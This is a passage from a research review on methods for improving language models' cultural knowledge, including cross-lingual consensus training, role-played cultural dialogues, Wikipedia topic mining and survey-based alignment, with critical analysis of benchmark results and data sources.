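Accuracy in English rose in every region. The average gain in the table is 5.37 points, although the paper's abstract gives 5.03. Average accuracy in local languages rose only slightly, and only because English counts as the local language of Britain and the United States. Across the other 14 regions, the average fell from 40.69% to 40.48%, and accuracy dropped in nine of them.

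Soegeng and colleagues blame the losses in low-resource languages on a lack of data. Assam and West Java had one training example each. But accuracy on English questions still rose by 4.8 points for Assam, 7.7 for West Java, and 3.3 for Britain, which had no cultural examples. The model can't have learned much about Assam from one example, so some of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer this kind of question.

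Choosing answers by consistency accounted for roughly three points of the gain, since English accuracy reached only 55.86% when the researchers chose answers at random. The rest of the gain probably came from the critique format and other parts of the training.

### Which language knows more

The results fit poorly with the idea that a model usually answers better in the local language. Before training, Llama was more accurate in the local language for only three of the 14 regions: Spain, Mexico and South Korea. The paper's breakdown of the cultural data lists 4,026 examples under local languages and 981 under English. If these are the languages of the training text, the model's answers were more consistent in English about 80% of the time, and the method mostly translated English answers into other languages.

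Low accuracy in a language doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, however. The model may know the custom and misread the question. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two with about 80 models and 13 languages. They used questions about local culture and questions that require no local knowledge, each in English and in the local language. From the answers, they estimated a model's ability $\theta$ on each combination, adjusted for how hard the questions were. They then calculated

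$$\text{knowledge gap}=\left(\theta^{\text{culture}}_{\text{local}}-\theta^{\text{culture}}_{\text{English}}\right)-\left(\theta^{\text{general}}_{\text{local}}-\theta^{\text{general}}_{\text{English}}\right)$$

The second bracket estimates how much worse the model is at the local language in general. It averaged −1.22 for Telugu and Nepali. On cultural questions the local language trailed English by only 0.27, so adjusting for that general weakness leaves a knowledge gap of 0.95 in favour of the local language. The gap favoured the local language in 98% of the reported combinations of model and language. Closed models that handle other languages well, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most cultural questions better in the local language even without the adjustment.

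This supports the hypothesis, but translation may inflate the result. The general questions came from a translated dataset, while the cultural ones were originally in the local language and Claude translated them into English. Anything lost in translation would therefore hurt performance in the local language on general questions and in English on cultural ones, and both effects would widen the gap. Native speakers checked the English versions, which should limit the problem.

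If the result holds, it is a problem for *Cross-Lingual Consensus*. A model's best knowledge of a custom could be in Amharic, but if it writes Amharic so poorly that its answers vary, the method would favor its English answers.

### When a consistent answer is wrong

Like other agreement filters, this method can keep a mistake that the model repeats, and a stereotype is exactly that kind of mistake.

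Take the couple who want to know about wedding gifts. Suppose that in English the model gives the same wrong custom 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. In the local language, it gives the right custom 60% of the time and four different wrong ones 10% of the time each. If two answers count as similar only when they name the same custom, the expected consistency is the chance that two answers match:

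$$C_{\text{English}}=0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82,\qquad C_{\text{local}}=0.6^2+4\times 0.1^2=0.40$$

The method trusts English, translates the wrong custom and trains the model to give it in the language where it was usually right.

In experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, naming a country made the stories more uniform and more stereotyped. The answers that look most reliable by this measure may be the ones that simplify a culture most.

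Questions with several good answers cause the reverse problem. A model that knows a dozen common breakfasts in Indonesia may name a different one each time, so it will look less certain than a model that knows only one. The similarity measure could also be less accurate for some languages. If the Qwen model represents Amharic poorly, it might rate all Amharic sentences as alike, or fail to recognize when two of them mean the same thing.

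CultureSPA and *Cross-Lingual Consensus* select answers by almost opposite rules. CultureSPA discards answers that stay the same when the prompt names a country, on the theory that they reflect bias. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* favors answers that stay the same when the model answers again. Both rules can be useful, but neither involves checking answers with people from the culture.

### Dialogues between cultural roles

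Survey answers provide limited cultural knowledge because they record that someone strongly agrees with a statement, but not the person's reasons or how they would behave. Other researchers have therefore had models act out conversations between people from particular cultures.

In *CulturePark* (2024), Li, Teney and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play both characters in dialogues about survey statements, such as that a main goal in life is to make one's parents proud. One character was Lily, an English speaker. The other was from one of eight cultures; Abdul, for example, represented Arabic culture. GPT-4 then extracted opinions about the culture from the dialogues and checked them, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. This produced about 41,000 training examples.

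The researchers trained a separate version of GPT-3.5 for each culture. For those models the dialogues were self-generated, although GPT-4 contributed to the final text. They also trained Llama 2 70B on the same data, which was teacher-generated for that model.

The tests mostly involved spotting hate speech, spam and other unwanted content. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.448 to 0.692 in Chinese and from 0.370 to 0.514 in Arabic, but only from 0.593 to 0.603 in Portuguese. The dialogues also worked better than lists of reasons that GPT-3.5 or even GPT-4, both now old models, wrote without a conversation.

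Here the training transferred to a rather different task, which is more encouraging than the finding in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) that training on value questions transfers poorly to detecting offensive language. The reasons and customs in the dialogues may have helped the transfer.

The result is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge because every dialogue started from a real survey answer. The prompt gave Abdul the attitude of people from his culture and told him to keep to it. In an example without this guidance, he expressed opinions that contradicted theirs. The model could elaborate on an Arab point of view, but the view itself had to come from survey respondents.

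Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, used scenes closer to everyday life. Their method, CLCA, places two characters in a social situation and gives each a private goal. GPT-4 adapted the scenes to each culture, for instance by moving a conversation from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou. Llama 3.1 70B played both characters, prompted with social science descriptions of the culture, and GPT-4 filtered the conversations. The researchers then trained seven smaller models on the results, so all of this data came from teacher models.

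Some of the training examples also explained what a speaker intended. According to one, a character stays humble because Chinese culture expects humility towards someone older or of higher status.

The test used 44 questions from the World Values Survey and personas based on real respondents in Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. Instead of looking only at the most common answer, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the model's distribution of answers and people's, where lower is better. They also counted how often the model gave the same answer as the individual it was imitating. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

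| Training data | KL divergence | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.590 | 32.9% |
| Mathematics conversations | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Explanations of intent only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Role-played conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Conversations and explanations | 0.511 | 39.7% |

Combining the conversations with the explanations worked far better than using either alone. The model may have learned how people behave from the conversations, and how that behaviour relates to values from the explanations.

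Training on conversations about mathematics lowered the divergence by 0.019, although they contain almost nothing about culture. That is a larger drop than CLCA produced for Mistral 7B (0.005) or the smallest Llama model (0.015), and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse with CLCA. Small changes in a survey score can therefore come from almost any further training. CultureSPA's study has no such control, so part of its gain of about one point could come from further training alone.

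CLCA also tested transfer between languages. The conversations were in English, but when the researchers asked the survey questions in Chinese, German, Spanish and Japanese, all six multilingual models improved on average. Llama 3.1 8B improved about as much as it had in English, and its share of matching answers rose by almost 12 points. A model can evidently apply what it learns about a culture in English when it answers in that culture's language, at least for languages with plenty of training text.

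The choice of teacher mattered too. With conversations from Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B's divergence fell only to 0.562. The Qwen data was smaller after filtering and sometimes mixed languages, so this doesn't show that a teacher from the same family is better. Liu and colleagues also warn that role-played data can contain stereotypes and caricatures. The filter may not catch them, because GPT-4 judged whether a conversation fitted the culture, and it could accept a caricature as a good fit.

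## What cultural data from outside the model adds

CultureSPA and *Cross-Lingual Consensus* assume that a model contains more knowledge about a culture than its answers reflect. The opposing hypothesis is that some cultural knowledge is missing from the model and has to come from people or from texts they wrote.

### Cultural content at each stage of training

Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs looked for the problem in the training data. They had Command A, a Cohere model, label 5.6 million texts and prompts from ten datasets. The cultural label covered customs, social norms, values and stereotypes, as well as local details such as the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees.

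| Dataset | Used for | Cultural share | Share of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% | under 0.1% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT on instructions | 12% | 42% |
| UltraFeedback | Alignment | 18% | 4% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | under 1% | 89% |

The researchers call this decline the culture funnel, though the share doesn't fall at every step. UltraFeedback has a larger cultural share than Dolci because much of Dolci is mathematics, which rarely mentions a culture. Within the arts and humanities, the share falls at every step, from 88% to 49%, then 36%, then 26%. If UltraFeedback had Dolci's mix of subjects, about 10% of it would be cultural, slightly less than Dolci's 12%.

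The drop after pretraining is harder to interpret. Command A was given whole web documents but only the prompts from the later datasets, and a long document is more likely to contain a local reference. The mix of subjects also matters, since the cultural share of the pretraining sample would be about 35% instead of 65% if it had Dolci's mix.

People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Agreement among three native speakers ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels this noisy can show a fall from 65% to under 1%, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

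The funnel doesn't show that models lack cultural knowledge. They could learn it in pretraining and then use it less because later training rarely requires it. If so, the right prompt might still bring it out. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much models forget.

Geography is better evidence of real gaps. Of the 50 places that appear most often in the cultural texts of the pretraining sample, only one is in Africa and only one is in South America. But the imbalance partly reflects the sampling. The sample includes about 10,000 documents for each language except English, so Spanish counts no more than much smaller languages.

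### Labels that add no new facts

Sahu and colleagues then tested whether their labels could improve a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya. They used 50,000 Dolci prompts in English and translations into 66 other languages. Extra training on only the cultural examples hardly helped the model answer cultural questions. Its score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd's etiquette questions and fell by 0.8 on BLEnD's questions about daily life. Its mathematics score fell by 5.0 points.

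A more successful approach was to train the base version of Tiny Aya on all the examples and add the labels to the text, including the country and the type of cultural content. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised the NormAd score from 65.4% to 73.4% and the score on BBQ, the stereotype test, by 6 points. But the labels helped on NormAd only when the model answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step, they lowered its score from 68.6% to 64.7%.

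The labels can help a model use the cultural content in its data, but they don't add cultural content. The score on BLEnD, the test that depends most on knowing local facts, fell by a point.

### Topics that stand apart in one language

To fill real gaps, a developer needs topics that the model wouldn't raise by itself. *C-Mining*, a method from the technology company Huawei and a Chinese university, looks for them in Wikipedia:

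1. Discard articles about dates, quantities and other generic subjects, along with disjointed ones.
2. Have a multilingual model turn each title and opening paragraph into numbers that represent its meaning, and group similar articles into clusters.
3. Keep clusters of at least five articles in which more than 80% are in the same language.
4. Give the central terms of each cluster to a large model, Qwen3-235B, and have it write questions and answers about them.

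Articles about apples lie close together whatever language they are in. The Chinese concept of *jianghu*, a separate moral and social order in old China, has no close equivalent elsewhere, so articles about it stay in a Chinese cluster.

The researchers trained two smaller Qwen models on 50,000 of the resulting examples. Wikipedia's editors supplied the topics, and a teacher model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the text.

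The main test was CulturalBench-Hard. Each of its roughly 1,200 questions consists of four true-or-false statements, and the model has to judge all four correctly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.75% before training and 40.78% after.

With the larger Qwen3-32B, the selected topics raised the score from 44.62% to 46.98%, while random Wikipedia topics lowered it to 43.31%. The choice of topics therefore mattered, and practice on a strong teacher's questions can't explain the gain by itself.

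It is still unclear whether the training added knowledge. The researchers suggest that their topics "activate dormant cultural knowledge", which is the same hypothesis behind self-teaching. In mathematics, Xu, Yan and colleagues got closer to an answer by selecting problems that the model had almost never solved. A cultural version would select customs that a model gets wrong in hundreds of attempts, then compare training on the model's own data with training on data from people. None of the cultural studies here did this.

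### Two comparisons that disagree

CulturalBench asks about facts rather than opinions, so it can also show whether survey-based training carries over beyond surveys. *C-Mining* compares its method with CultureSPA and with two methods that use outside data, CultureLLM and CultureBank. CultureLLM, from the group behind CulturePark, starts with people's answers to the World Values Survey and uses a GPT-4 model to produce variations. CultureBank draws on posts from TikTok and Reddit.

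In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested the same three methods on the same Qwen model and on Google's larger Gemma 3 27B. They also merged several handmade datasets. The table shows CulturalBench-Hard scores in percent.

| Training data | Source of the cultural content | Qwen2.5-7B, *C-Mining* | Qwen2.5-7B, Yao and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.75 | 38.90 | 46.59 |
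| CultureSPA | A language model | 30.18 | 36.25 | 48.00 |
| CultureLLM | Survey respondents | 38.99 | 34.79 | 46.31 |
| CultureBank | Social media users | 40.13 | 27.34 | 41.88 |
| Merged datasets | Human annotators | not tested | 40.11 | 44.28 |
| *C-Mining* | Wikipedia | 40.78 | not tested | not tested |
| *CAReDiO* | A language model | not tested | 40.20 | 48.88 |

Outside data clearly improves the scores in the first column, but most of that improvement does not appear in the second. Training on CultureBank raised the score by 5 points in one study and lowered it by nearly 12 in the other. The untrained model's scores also differ by 4 points between the studies, so the testing procedures can't have been the same. *C-Mining*'s lead over CultureBank is about eight questions.

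In both studies, CultureSPA left Qwen below its starting point, so the method's small gain on survey questions evidently doesn't guarantee better knowledge of everyday customs. But CultureSPA raised Gemma's score by 1.4 points, and in the *C-Mining* study it raised Qwen's score on BLEnD from 77.12% to 78.69%, so it doesn't always harm such knowledge.

The results of *CAReDiO* itself do not fit the missing-knowledge hypothesis well. In its main experiments, the model being trained plays 21 people, including ordinary members of a culture and experts on it, and writes the questions and answers. The method selects answers that these characters consider typical of the culture and that differ from the answers for other cultures. Training on this data, which contains no new facts from people, matched training on the merged human datasets for Qwen and beat it by 4.6 points for Gemma.

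Qwen also did better on open-ended questions after training on the *CAReDiO* data, with a judge model rating its answers 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.35 after training on the human datasets. But the *CAReDiO* examples were about 12 times as long, so Qwen may have learned to write fuller answers rather than more accurate ones.

### From survey answers to other questions

Training on people's survey answers seems to transfer best to other surveys. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the World Values Survey and tested it for 11 countries on the International Social Survey Programme, a separate survey with its own questions. Their score compares the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers, and 100 is a perfect match.

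The untrained model scored 81.25. CultureSPA added 0.36 points, while SimLLM, a method that trains on people's answers, added 3.24. The study's own method, which also teaches the model how answers shift with gender, education, residence and marital status, added 4.62. But a version of CultureLLM that learned only the most common answer in each group lost 0.95 points. This suggests that training on human data can make a model less representative if it discards the disagreement in the data.

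In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the disagreement in Americans' answers to Pew Research Center polls. On one question, for example, the model had to learn that 54% of people called education spending a top priority and 34% called it important but not a top priority.

On new questions, the average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, nearly as low as on the training questions (0.12). Part of this gain required no understanding of the questions, because a single change to the model's temperature, which spreads its answers more evenly, reduced the distance to 0.17 without training.

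Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others. Nearly every combination improved, but unevenly. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions, after training on politics or COVID-19. A model that had merely become less confident in its answers would improve a little on every topic, so only the larger gains are good evidence of transfer between topics.

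The effects on unrelated abilities were hard to predict. Training on the polls lowered accuracy on almost all of 15 randomly chosen subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Training on answers from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said, raised accuracy, but about a third of the model's short stories then broke off early and its jokes stopped before the punchline. The model is very small and the polls covered only the United States, so the study is weak evidence about transfer between cultures.

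### From opinions to a practical task

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether survey knowledge helps a model recognise offensive language and other unwanted content. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with SFT on CultureLLM-style examples from nine countries. In a second version, they kept only the questions, had the model write its own answers, and used RL to reinforce those that GPT-4o-mini judged to agree with the country's survey norms. The figures below are averages over the nine countries, on scales from 0 to 100.

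| Training | Match with the survey | Content moderation | Countries that improved on moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 41.2 | none |
| SFT on ready-made answers | 79.5 | 42.1 | 5 of 9 |
| RL on the model's own answers | 82.8 | 48.2 | 8 of 9 |

With SFT, the model's match with the survey data improved for every country, but hardly any of the improvement carried over to moderation. RL transferred better, although China alone accounts for more than 40% of the gain. In the RL version, the model in training wrote the text, and another model judged it against a standard supplied by people. Survey data may be more useful for judging a model's answers than as text to copy. But the two versions also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers.

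### Whether survey training makes cultures look alike

Zhang, Xu and Zhang found that models trained on survey data gave more similar answers for different countries. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, looked for a related problem outside surveys. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures, then tested how well each adapter identified offensive posts from every culture.

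Let $M_{i,j}$ be the score of culture $i$'s add-on on posts from culture $j$. Their measure of distinctiveness is

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

If the Korean add-on scores 30 on Korean posts and the best of the ten scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75. The measure reaches 1 when no add-on beats the local one anywhere.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
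|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone can make cultures look alike and that adding narratives consistently helps. In their results, however, only adding NormAd by itself raised the score for all three models. Adding both sources lowered the score for two models and left Llama's unchanged.

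A low score means that another culture's add-on often does better than the local one. The experiment therefore shows that survey answers alone were often not enough for a model to learn what offends people in a particular place. The score doesn't measure how similar the add-ons are, because ten identical add-ons would all tie for best and score a perfect 1.

NormAd may have helped because it describes behaviour in specific situations, though its text is partly model-written. *NormAd* (2024) used a language model to turn notes on a country's customs into a rule of thumb and a story of up to five sentences. As in *C-Mining*, the cultural content came from outside the model that put it into words.

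Human data can also move an error from one group to another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) picked the five demographic groups that Bielik-11B, a Polish model, represented worst, which were older Americans. They trained the model on those groups' survey answers and tested it on a held-out question about how important God is in a person's life. The error fell by 16.8%, and all five groups improved, but the five worst-represented groups were now all older Chinese people. The result comes from a single question, on which Chinese and American answers differ sharply.

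### Whom each source leaves out

Surveys are the best of these sources for showing how opinion divides within a country. The latest wave of the World Values Survey used nationally representative samples totalling 93,728 people in 64 countries. But Poland did not take part, so Czolgowski and Iyasele used Slovaks instead. They also had to drop nine of 72 demographic groups because each had fewer than ten respondents. The International Social Survey Programme had no comparable data for Egypt, Ethiopia or Nigeria, so Luo and colleagues had to test those countries on the survey they had used for training. Surveys also cover only the questions that researchers thought to ask.

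Community accounts can raise topics that no survey covers. After training with *C-Mining*, Qwen mentioned that families clean the house before Chinese New Year to sweep away bad luck. These sources leave out people who don't post online or edit Wikipedia, and some accounts come from outsiders, such as a CultureBank question from a shy traveller who has heard that Americans are friendly. *C-Mining* also sorts articles by language, so it can't distinguish Mexican customs from Argentine ones, and it will tend to miss a smaller group that writes in the same language as a larger one.

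Native speakers can contribute what they know and correct a model's mistakes. Contributors from many countries wrote the Aya Dataset's prompts, 68% of which are cultural, more than five times Dolci's share. The main obstacle is cost. *C-Mining* estimates that paying people to search a million entries for cultural topics would cost more than $50,000, compared with about $11 for its method. Sahu and colleagues also consider community data too expensive to collect for every subject, task and region.

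Small panels can't represent a whole country either. Yao and colleagues had three annotators per culture compare the models' answers, and Sahu and colleagues' annotators all had university degrees. When Sahu and colleagues asked users where AI most needs better cultural awareness, 44 of the 81 people who replied lived in the United States or Canada.
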